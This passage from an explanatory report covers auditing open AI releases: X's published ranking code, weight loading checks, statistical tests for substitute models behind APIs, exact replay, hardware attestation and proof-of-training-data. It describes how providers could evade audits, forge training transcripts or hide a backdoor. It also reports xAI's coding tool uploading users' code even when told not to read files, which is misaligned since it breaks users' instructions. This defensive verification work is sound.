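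The next major update came in May. A copy of its introduction, *x algorithm*, describes a runnable pipeline with a demonstration model of about 3 GB, called "mini Phoenix". X also added code for placing advertisements and classifying posts by content. But the tuning values were still missing. *x-algo*, an outside analysis of the May code, reports that X had redacted the module that holds them. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras describes a similar gap in Grox, the component that uses a language model to judge posts. The released code shows which judgements the model returns, but not the prompt it is given.

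In July Musk promised to open X's entire codebase and let outside reviewers check the running system against it, according to TechNews's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August X published a release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. It includes the code for training and serving Phoenix, the visibility filters and the engagement weights, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). A like now has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to moderators −234.

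If the values are the ones X uses, this fully answered the January complaint about weights. X had withheld the weights for security reasons only seven months earlier, but it had published similar ones in 2023, so the security concern was probably never very strong.

X partly addressed the complaint about the missing model by giving some outside researchers early access, and they trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This suggests that the Phoenix code has no dead ends that stop it from running. But the model they trained is not the one that ranks the live feed. X also supplied only synthetic training examples and small configurations for experiments, which don't help settle Foroughifar's worry about bias.

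X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. X said spammers and other bad actors could use them to get around the rules, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. This is the usual argument for keeping a spam filter private, and it is a better reason than the one given for withholding the weights. But without these systems, an auditor can read the August filters and still not know how a post gets the labels they act on. The 2025 code had much the same gap.

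An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing*, lists further gaps, including Phoenix's live weights, the advertising auction and Grox's prompts. It also reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. The guide is a weak source, but anyone can easily check the cutoffs in the repository. If the report is right, 9.99 is another placeholder that a careless reader could mistake for a real value.

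### What the published weights still leave open

Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report cancelled out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added an explanation to the code the next day. The system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, and does not count the likes and reports a post already has. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

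Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, to the score. The report subtracts 234 × 0.00001, or 0.00234, which is less than a quarter as much. An outsider would need the live model's predictions to know the balance for a real post.

Other parts of the ranking no longer have this problem. When several posts by one author compete for places in a feed, the system reduces the score of each one after the first. The published settings are a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another outside reading of the August code, says the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, as happens if the decay applies only to the part of the score above the floor. A reader with only the settings might guess 50% and 25%. This component is in Class I because the release includes both the formula and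 its values, so anyone can check the figures.

The same analysis found mechanisms in the code that are switched off, including an alternative way of scoring posts. It also counted about sixty predictions that feed into each score, whereas the analysis of the May code counted 19. X may have added the others over the summer or left them out in May, and the two releases alone can't show which. This ambiguity is a practical reason to update the public code in step with production.

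### Doing the same with a language model

Releases of language models usually include the model but not the code that produced it, the opposite gap from X's January release. Islam and Zaman, for example, found little information about training in 27 of 41 releases. In these releases, an auditor can trace a chatbot's answer back to the weights but no further, though there is still a good deal to check.

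The easiest test is to load the weights. A weights file is a collection of named tables of numbers, and the architecture code specifies which tables it should contain. Standard loading programs can report any that are missing or left over. If Tarn's model.py describes a network with 40 layers and weights.bin has tables for 39, the file is incomplete. A leftover set of tables named "image_encoder", with no matching code in model.py, would suggest that Tarn has a version that accepts pictures and has not released that part.

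After loading the model, the auditor should ask it a few questions, because a model can load without errors and still produce nonsense. An auditor can test a small model in an afternoon on an ordinary computer. The largest models need several specialised processors, which an auditor can rent.

The next step is to search the code and settings for references to anything the release lacks. Training code may name datasets, earlier checkpoints to start from, and other models that score or filter the text. Inference code may include references to system prompts, filters and outside services. A program can collect most of these names automatically, but a person still has to check whether the code uses them. For example, a settings file might name textbooks.txt, which is not in the release. If train.py never opens textbooks.txt, the reference may be left over from an abandoned experiment. If train.py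 does open it, the auditor has found a missing file that the code uses and can ask Tarn about it.

This search works best on code that the developer has not cleaned up. If train.py is a tidy rewrite, as in one of the earlier versions of Tarn's release, Tarn could easily have removed every mention of the textbooks, and the code would still run on corpus.txt alone. Finding no dead ends therefore shows that the released code is self-contained, but it is only weak evidence that the developer used nothing else.

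A release can also run properly because the developer has supplied a small model in place of the real one. X's introduction labelled mini Phoenix as a demonstration, but another developer might be less clear. File size gives a rough check. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so the K2 Horizon flagship, with 375 billion weights, should take up about 750 GB, which is close to the listed 758 GB. A 3 GB file at the same precision would hold only about 1.5 billion weights. Developers also publish compressed versions that use fewer bytes per weight, so the auditor should confirm the number format before concluding that a model is too small.

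### Regenerating the published scores

The most demanding of these checks is to rerun the developer's tests and see whether the scores match the published ones. It requires the weights, inference code, test questions and grading program to be present and to work together.

In *Numbat*, Tran and Dang (2026) describe machine-learning software they wrote and tested by training a model with 25.9 million weights to find objects in pictures, following the recipe of an established model. Their model scored 0.4956 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They got this score by exporting the weights and running the established model's own testing program, rather than their own software. They also released the weights, the measurements from each pass through the training data, and a full record of the run's settings.

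An outsider can therefore load the released weights into the same testing program and should get 0.4956 or very close to it. If the result is clearly different, some part of the release is missing or does not match. An outsider should not expect these weights to reach the established model's published score of 0.502. The gap between the two scores reflects how well Tran and Dang reproduced someone else's training.

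Their work also shows how a small omission can change a score without warning. A bug in their program for opening JPEG images shifted the pixel values by an average of 9 to 20 brightness levels. Nothing crashed, and they found the fault only by comparing their images with those from a standard program. If a developer leaves out the code that prepares the inputs, an outsider has to write a replacement and may introduce a similar error. For language models, the equivalent is the code that puts a question into the format the model saw in training. A model can do much worse on the same questions in an unfamiliar format, and the outsider might then wrongly accuse the developer of inflating the score.

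Test results also vary because a chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance. Suppose that Tarn reports 41 failures in 300 tests. If that is the model's true average and the tests are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures is at most the square root of 300 × 0.137 × 0.863, or about 6. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most about 8.4, so two runs of the same model with the same settings will usually be within 17 failures of each other. A rerun with 50 failures is within that range, but 80 failures would mean that something is different, and the auditor should check the question format and settings before suspecting the weights. If Tarn publishes the settings that control the randomness, or switches it off for the tests, the auditor can expect a much closer match.

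Rerunning 300 short questions costs very little. Rerunning a large set of tests in which the model works for hours on each task can cost a great deal, so an auditor may have to choose a random sample. A perfect match shows that the released files can produce the published result, but not that the chatbot Tarn's customers use runs on those files, because two checkpoints from the same training run can easily get the same score.

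## Is the released model or code the one in use?

Rerunning the published tests can't show whether Tarn's customers are using the released model, so the auditor has to compare the live service with the released files. How closely the auditor can compare them depends on what the company provides. Some companies provide only the chatbot's answers, while others also provide the probabilities behind the answers, the details needed to replay an answer exactly, or a signed statement generated by the hardware.

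### Comparing two sets of answers

Anyone can run the released weights on a rented computer and give them the same questions as the live chatbot. Comparing one answer from each provides almost no evidence, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. With many answers from each, an auditor can run a two-sample test, which estimates how often two sets of answers would differ at least this much if the same model had produced both.

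*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of this kind for checking companies that run other developers' published models. The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. It averages this count separately for pairs of answers from the released weights, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. It then adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the mixed one.

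Suppose two answers from weights.bin match at 20 positions on average, two answers from Tarn's chatbot match at 22, and a mixed pair matches at 15. The result is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. If one model had written everything, the three averages would be about equal and the result close to zero. To check whether 12 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate, and repeat 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 12 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ, with an accepted 5% risk of a false alarm.

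Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's power, the share of real differences it detects, had a median of 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which barely affects a model's answers. When they replaced the model with a different one, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

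They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. Perplexity's copy of one model gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples continuing a passage about a book of interviews, while the original weights gave varied details. The repetition could come from a setting that makes the output less random, so a failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test.

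### Finding a few substitutes among genuine answers

A company can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If nine in ten answers still come from the released model, average scores hardly change. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this case in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The auditor asks the service each question once, generates many answers to it from the released weights, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so clustered ranks indicate a difference.

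*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce. Its method has four steps.

1. Run each answer through the released weights and record how surprising each token is. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.9 scores about 0.1 and one with probability 0.001 scores about 6.9.
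2. Add up the surprise over the whole answer, subtract the total that the model's own writing would produce on average, and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, is usually near zero for a genuine answer.
3. Adjust the assumed temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, until the z scores of the whole batch add up to about zero.
4. Count the answers with z above 3, and flag the service if there are more than honest services would normally produce.

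The third step works because a legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model that handles a tenth of the requests leaves a few answers far from the rest.

Mei and colleagues tried this on two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute model using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and ordinary ones up to 400.

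| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | Previous Qwen release, run by an outside company | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, ordinary answers | Previous Qwen release, run by an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen, ordinary answers | Previous Qwen release, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, short answers | Cheaper Gemma model | 29% | 89% | 100% |
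| Gemma, ordinary answers | Cheaper Gemma model | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rows involve the same substitute model, but the test nearly always missed it when the developer ran that model. How a company runs a model can evidently affect the result as much as which model it runs. This is a problem for someone checking a release, because a developer's previous version is a likely substitute in a service that should have been updated.

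On 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and used two to eight minutes of time on one graphics processor (GPU). In the same comparison, the older tests by Gao and by Zhu and their colleagues caught none of the 10% substitutions. This comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves and required them to accept a wide range of honest settings they were not built for.

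*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a way to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model, and which model that is. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models by the tools they use, such as a search or a file editor, instead of by their prose. It told the two checkpoints apart in all 630 pairs tested.

If the weights aren't public, an auditor needs a trusted service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared unofficial resellers of closed models with the developers' own services. Answers that one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on two sets of test questions. The researchers warn that passing doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the questions asked. This method can't check a developer's own service, because the auditor would be comparing the service with itself.

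All these tests assume that the company treats the auditor like any other customer. A company that recognises the test questions can send them to the model it claims to use and send everything else to a cheaper one. In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) addressed this for image classifiers by generating many ordinary-looking pictures close to the point where the model's answer would change. They detected altered models with fewer than ten queries. For chatbots, auditors can get some of the same protection by drawing their questions from real conversations and sending them from ordinary accounts over several days.

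### Why an honest service can fail

Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Auditors disagree about whether the result is still the same model. Gao and colleagues accepted 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful. Mei and colleagues also counted 8-bit and some 4-bit versions as honest, though their test still flagged some 4-bit Gemma services in about a third of audits with ordinary answers. An auditor should decide before testing which versions count as the same model, preferably based on the developer's declared scope.

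A system prompt causes more trouble. One Qwen service openly adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with ordinary ones, though the service may well have been running the right weights. Tarn's release doesn't include a system prompt, so Tarn could fail this test even if weights.bin is the file its chatbot uses. Settings that discourage repetition have a similar effect. Before Mei and colleagues allowed for them, their test falsely flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits.

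Filters can replace an answer with a refusal or cut it short. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing harmless questions that filters are unlikely to block. Routing is harder to deal with. Many companies openly send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so a set of easy questions might never reach the released model. The auditor should use questions of varying difficulty and report the results for each difficulty level separately.

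Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a test result from March may not hold in June. To detect a change, an auditor can save a dated set of answers and later use it as the reference in place of the released weights. Gao and colleagues suggest this use of their test, and it works even for a model whose weights are secret. The test shows only that the answers have changed, so the auditor has to ask the company whether it replaced the model or just edited the system prompt.

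### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token along with the text. The auditor can then compare the models much more directly, by feeding the same text into weights.bin and checking whether it produces the same probabilities. If Tarn's service gives the next token a probability of 0.6213 and the auditor's copy gives it 0.6209, the difference is probably harmless, because different chips and programs round numbers differently.

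To set a tolerance, the auditor can run the released weights on several kinds of hardware and measure how much the results vary. If the runs stay within 0.002 of each other, a difference of 0.05 needs another explanation. A 400-token answer provides 400 comparisons, so a few answers can be more informative than hundreds compared by wording alone. A hidden system prompt would still make the results differ, even with identical weights, because it changes the text the model responds to.

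A dishonest company could serve a different model and run the released one in the background to report the expected probabilities. This would cancel any saving from serving a cheaper model, so it is a more realistic worry if the company wants to hide a change in the model's behaviour and is willing to pay to run both.

With more help from the company, the auditor can also check the choice of words. A program picks each word using a random number, and it generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the company shares the seed, the auditor can repeat the choices on the released weights. Most of the words should match even if the rounding differs slightly. Mei and colleagues cite several methods from 2024 and 2025 for verifying a company's answers with its cooperation, despite small numerical differences.

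### Replaying an answer exactly

The check is simpler if the replay matches perfectly, but replays on GPUs don't normally do so, even with the randomness switched off. A GPU can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. For example, a common number format keeps only about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. In that format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

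A model adds millions of numbers for each token. The server processes many customers' requests together, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The totals can therefore vary slightly with how busy the service is, though usually too little to matter. But if two words are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that word may then be different.

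In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. Its engineers then rewrote the routines that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines slowed a job from 26 seconds with standard software to 42 seconds. Widely used programs for running models have since added similar modes.

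The auditor also needs the same software version and usually the same type of chip. Research cited by Mei and colleagues found that the program used to run a model can change the model's output even when the weights and settings stay the same.

If Tarn adopted such a system, it would publish a hash of each version of the model on the day it went live and label each answer with the version, seed and settings. An auditor with the weights could check them against the published hash, then replay a random sample of past answers. If a long answer matched word for word, another model almost certainly did not write it. An auditor with only the hash couldn't replay answers but could see when Tarn changed versions. If Tarn kept the weights private, a confidential reviewer would have to do the replays.

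The record must also include the system prompt, or the replay will fail. The auditor should choose the answers only after Tarn has committed to the labels. Otherwise Tarn could run the released model on only the chosen questions and supply those answers afterwards.

A published hash is not enough without such a check because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can publish the hash of the correct file while running a different one. The replay connects the file with what a customer received.

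### Attested serving

Secure hardware can link the release to the system in use without a replay. The customer's program compares the hash in the server's attestation with the one Tarn published, and checks the chip's signature with the chip maker's public key. It then encrypts the question so that only the program inside the trusted execution environment can read it. Without this encryption, Tarn could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

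Apple uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for its phones to handle. Apple publishes a log of the software its servers run, and a phone will send a request only to a server that can prove it runs software from the log. Customers don't have to test anything, and the check covers every request instead of a sample. However, researchers have found ways to attack the kind of hardware that produces this proof.

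Attestation covers only what the environment measures. If Tarn's attested program fetches its system prompt from an ordinary server, Tarn can change the prompt without changing the hash. The same is true of any other setting outside the measured files. To prevent this, Tarn would need to include those settings in the measurement or have the program refuse instructions from outside.

### A change of behaviour without a change of code

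In July 2026, xAI (also called SpaceXAI) reversed a behavior of its coding assistant, Grok Build, without changing the program that customers run on their own computers. *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*, by a researcher known as cereblab, records the network traffic of version 0.2.93. In a test on a 12 GB folder, the program sent 5.1 GB to online storage but exchanged only 192 KB with the language model, according to Next's *Grok Build envoyait des dépôts vers le cloud*. It uploaded the project even when cereblab told it not to read any files. The Register reported that the uploads included secrets that users had deleted from their projects' history, according to The Verge's *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase*.

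The Hacker News (2026) reported that cereblab tested the same version six more times on 13 July and saw no uploads. xAI's server was now sending the program the setting "disable_codebase_upload: true". Another developer received the same setting, but xAI did not confirm whether it applied to every account. The program's hash would have been the same before and after the change. Next pointed out that xAI could turn the uploads back on in the same way.

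Here cereblab could see the change because the program ran on a computer cereblab controlled. With a chatbot, the equivalent switch is on the company's servers, where a customer can't watch the traffic.

xAI published Grok Build's source code soon afterwards, about 844,530 lines of it, according to The Decoder. The programmer Willison (2026) found that the upload code was still there, but that one of its functions now always returned an error. This is a firmer barrier than the server setting, because xAI would have to change the program to remove it. But it protects only customers whose copy of Grok Build comes from this source code. An outsider could compile the code and compare the result with the program that xAI distributes, provided that compiling the same code always gives the same file.

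The published code also includes a small file that records which version of xAI's internal code it came from, according to the introduction to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*. Outsiders can't see the internal code, so the file is useful mainly to reviewers who have access to it. No version of the source code could show what happened to the files xAI had already collected. Musk promised to delete them, but no independent audit had confirmed the deletion when The Next Web covered the case in *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

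A version record for an AI service should therefore include its settings as well as its files. Tarn could hash the weights, code, system prompt, filter rules and switches together, and publish a new dated hash whenever any of them changed. An auditor would then know that something had changed on 13 July, for example, and could ask what.

### Musk's promise of outside reviewers

In July, two days after the Grok Build change, Musk promised that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. He said the outside reviewers would also "confirm that the open source code is what is running" (quoted in FOSS Force, 2026). *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (It's FOSS) described the reviewers as a possible answer to a common complaint that companies publish one version of their code and use another.

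The promise was the right one for this problem, but Musk did not say in his post who would choose the reviewers, when they would start, whether they could publish what they found, or whether they would see the settings and the trained models. X's ranking depends on both, and a review of the code alone could miss a switch like the one in Grok Build. Musk says the algorithm changes often, so a single inspection would soon be out of date. Social Media Today's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* doubted that he would keep the promise, given his record, but it relied partly on the false claim that the release promised for January 2026 never happened.

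X's August release did not fully meet the first half of the promise, because it left out the Grok tools that predict rule-breaking. According to Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. But running the ranker elsewhere, as the researchers with early access did, doesn't show what X's own servers run.

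X also announced a tool that could help outsiders make a limited check. According to Arab 48's *سابقة* (2026), it lets users who have posted at least ten times in the previous month download a file about their account, including signs that X has limited the account's reach. X planned to test the tool first on a small group of accounts at least a year old. Users could run the published filters on their own posts and compare the results with the file. A clear mismatch would be worth investigating, but a match would be weaker evidence because X produces the file itself and users would still lack the labels from the withheld Grok tools.

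By early December 2026, no public report of the promised review of X's running system seems to have appeared.

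## Did the released code and data produce the released weights?

Suppose Tarn proves that its chatbot runs on weights.bin. Its customers then know which file they are using, but not how Tarn made it. Tarn also published train.py, settings.txt and corpus.txt, so an auditor could run the code on the data and check whether the same weights come out. A match would show that these files produced weights.bin. But few auditors can afford to try, and even an honest developer using ordinary software would probably not get the same weights again.

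### Why retraining is rarely a usable check

An auditor who retrained Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, would have to spend about as much as the original training cost. Most published estimates of that cost are between $60 million and $120 million, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that retrained every model to check it would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

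Rounding is a deeper problem than cost. GPUs add numbers in a varying order during training, which changes how the sums are rounded, and these small differences build up because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore still end up with slightly different weights (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). If an auditor's copy doesn't match weights.bin, Tarn may still have been honest. Comparing test scores instead could miss the secret textbooks, because a model trained with them could easily score about the same as one trained without them.

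The auditor also needs all the data and code. Tarn's release appears to include both, but most developers withhold at least the data. For those releases, only a reviewer with confidential access could attempt the check.

### Re-running parts of the record

An auditor can avoid most of the computation of a full re-run if the developer keeps a training transcript, which is a record of the run's code, settings, random seeds and data order, along with checkpoints saved along the way. (The separate file transcripts.txt contains test exchanges.) The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each re-run starts from the developer's weights, so rounding differences have little time to grow.

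Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done by outside computers. To save money, the auditor re-runs only some segments between checkpoints, starting with those where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computing as honest training. But later researchers forged transcripts that passed the check and took less computing than honest training, according to *SciCheck* (2026).

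Even without those forgeries, proof-of-learning would be poorly suited to checking a release. It was designed to catch people who want credit for training they haven't paid for. Tarn has already paid for its training and wants to hide part of it, so it might be willing to spend extra on a convincing forgery.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed using the method for a purpose closer to Tarn's case. They wanted a public data trust, a national body that would collect web data and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. To check that a company had used no other data, the trust would first test whether the starting weights looked random, because the company could otherwise begin with a model already trained on private data. It would then re-run selected segments of training using only the trust's data and reject the transcript if the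 results were too far from the recorded checkpoints.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had found a way to choose the segments that came with a formal guarantee. They also expected the checks to be expensive and companies to resist handing over their weights. A company could pass the checks, then train the model further on its own data and deploy the new version. To prevent this, the trust would give the hash of the approved weights to the company's cloud provider, which would refuse to run anything else, but this wouldn't work for a company with its own computers.

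A transcript is only useful if its checkpoints are detailed enough to restart training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that, in addition to the weights, an auditor needs the running averages that the training program keeps, the state of its random number generator, and its position in the data and in the schedule that sets the size of each update. An auditor should check for this additional information, which the *PDE-OBS* release lacks, before renting any GPUs.

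### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal for their proof-of-training-data, which is meant to resist any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more compute than honest training. The developer gives the auditor a full training transcript, and the auditor applies several checks, some of which take little enough compute to run on every segment.

The developer first has to give up its choice of random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Forgery is much easier if the developer can choose these, so Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from a hash of the whole dataset. (Tarn may add a short random number of its own, so that it can run several experiments on the same data.) If Tarn changed one character of corpus.txt after training, the required order would change completely and the checkpoints wouldn't match it. This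 prevents Tarn from inventing a more respectable dataset afterwards, but Tarn could still use corpus.txt in the required order and also train on the textbooks in between.

The memorisation test checks whether the developer used a particular text when it says it did. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text's tokens less well on average. A text's memorisation score is the average loss on a set of held-out texts minus the loss on the text itself. If the held-out texts average 3.20 and a page of corpus.txt has a loss of 3.05, the page scores 0.15. The auditor calculates the score at the checkpoints before and after the segment in which Tarn says it used the page. If Tarn is telling the truth, the score should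 usually jump between the two checkpoints.

An auditor can also use these jumps to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The auditor finds the cutoff that 10% of the held-out texts fall below, then finds the share of the segment's texts that fall below it. Texts that Tarn skipped will have jumps like those of the held-out texts, so about 10% of them should fall below the cutoff. If 3% of the segment's texts are below it, Tarn skipped at most about 30% of the segment.

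Choi and colleagues tried all this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | Memorisation test | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | Memory of earlier data stops at the join | The weights jump at the join |
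| Invented checkpoints | No fresh memory of the data they supposedly came from | The loss on held-out text can look normal |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | No sign | The weights change unusually far, and a re-run gives different weights |
| Declared data left out | The missing texts look like unseen ones | A re-run should give different weights |

Using only 1% of the training texts, the memorisation test consistently distinguished honestly reported segments from those that left out as little as 5% of the data. It could not detect added data, because an auditor can't test texts that the developer never mentioned. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single segment, and the test missed both additions, which re-running the segment exposed.

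The low-compute checks would have added about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training. For each segment, the auditor measures the loss on 1% of its texts at two checkpoints and on two similar sets of comparison texts. Each of these four measurements takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. Re-running segments takes additional compute.

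Outsiders can sometimes use the memorisation test without the developer's help. Choi and colleagues also ran it on Pythia, a family of models whose developers had published the checkpoints and the exact data order. The effect was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million, where it faded towards the end of training. The same test should be possible on OLMo, which has many checkpoints and tools for reconstructing the data order. It isn't possible with Tarn's eight files, because weights.bin is the only checkpoint.

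The textbooks are added data, so only a re-run or an unusual change in the weights would reveal them. Choi and colleagues admit that a developer could probably add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. Their checks therefore can't detect most copyright violations, or a backdoor planted with a handful of examples. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it fixes the data order before training, and in reinforcement learning the model generates the examples during training.

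### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k random choices are all genuine is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. This holds only if a re-run always exposes a false segment.

| Share of segments that is false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
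| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

An audit that checks only a few training steps can easily miss a small number of false ones. For a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that checking ten has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, a 23% chance of catching at least one if there are five, and a 41% chance if there are ten. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of the steps are false, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 3 ÷ f checks.

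Suppose Tarn trained for 100,000 steps and used the textbooks in only ten of them, or 0.01% of the run. An auditor who checks 300 steps has a 3% chance of finding one of those ten. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to re-run about a quarter of the training. Each step in the run that Donaghy and colleagues describe covered about 4.7 million tokens, so ten steps of that size would be enough for a few hundred textbooks.

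Longer segments don't solve the problem. If Tarn saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, there would be 100 segments, and one of them would contain the textbooks. The auditor would be far more likely to choose it, but each check would take 1,000 times as much computation. The ten steps would also make up only 1% of the segment, so their effect might be hard to tell from rounding differences. An ordinary re-run has to allow for those differences, so a small addition can go undetected.

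The auditor should always re-run the first segment, to confirm that training began from the weights the seed produces, and compare the hash of the last checkpoint with that of weights.bin. Otherwise Tarn could put its undisclosed stage before the transcript starts or after it ends, where the auditor would not find it by sampling segments at random.

As with replayed answers, the developer should commit to the record before the auditor picks the sample. In Xia and colleagues' design, a public source of random numbers then determines the sample, but their prototype draws the numbers locally.

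An auditor might do better by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues tried this on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. They then planned audits of a smaller model, choosing sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. Compared with random sampling, the targeted audits took 49% less time for one kind of altered learning rate and 67% less for another. When all the false steps were skipped updates outside the suspicious group, the targeted audit took 38% longer. The savings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers knew where the false steps were when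 they set the sample sizes. An auditor should always reserve part of the budget for purely random checks.

### Replaying every step exactly

The tolerance is unnecessary if the developer trains in a way that anyone can repeat bit for bit. Gensyn, a company that builds tools for sharing AI training between computers, did this for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. It released the model in September 2026 with the full training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and published hashes for the individual steps.

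Exact replays usually require the same type of chip, but Donaghy and colleagues wanted a volunteer with an ordinary computer to be able to check the work of a large cluster. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip and calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. It also fixes the order of the data however many machines take part. To replay a step, the auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in the original cluster, one after another, and compares the final hash.

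When training is set up so that an honest replay produces matching hashes, rounding can't explain a mismatch. If Tarn had trained this way, even one undeclared page in a step would almost certainly change that step's hash. An auditor would still have to replay that step to detect the change, and Open-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps. Judging by the speed Gensyn reports for a single machine, one of the original GPUs would need about 15 minutes per step, or more than two years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore asks volunteers to divide the steps among themselves. The spot-check formula still applies to any steps they haven't replayed.

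Gensyn also needed more computing time to make exact replay possible. On the full cluster, training was about five times slower than with standard software, and closer to seven times slower with the hash computed after every step. Gensyn trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable OLMo model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests. Auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's calculation software, which the company describes as proprietary. Someone would need to inspect it independently, because a fault could affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

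*OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to use in training optimised for speed. Exact replay is more practical for fine-tuning, which is much shorter. Xia and colleagues exactly replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

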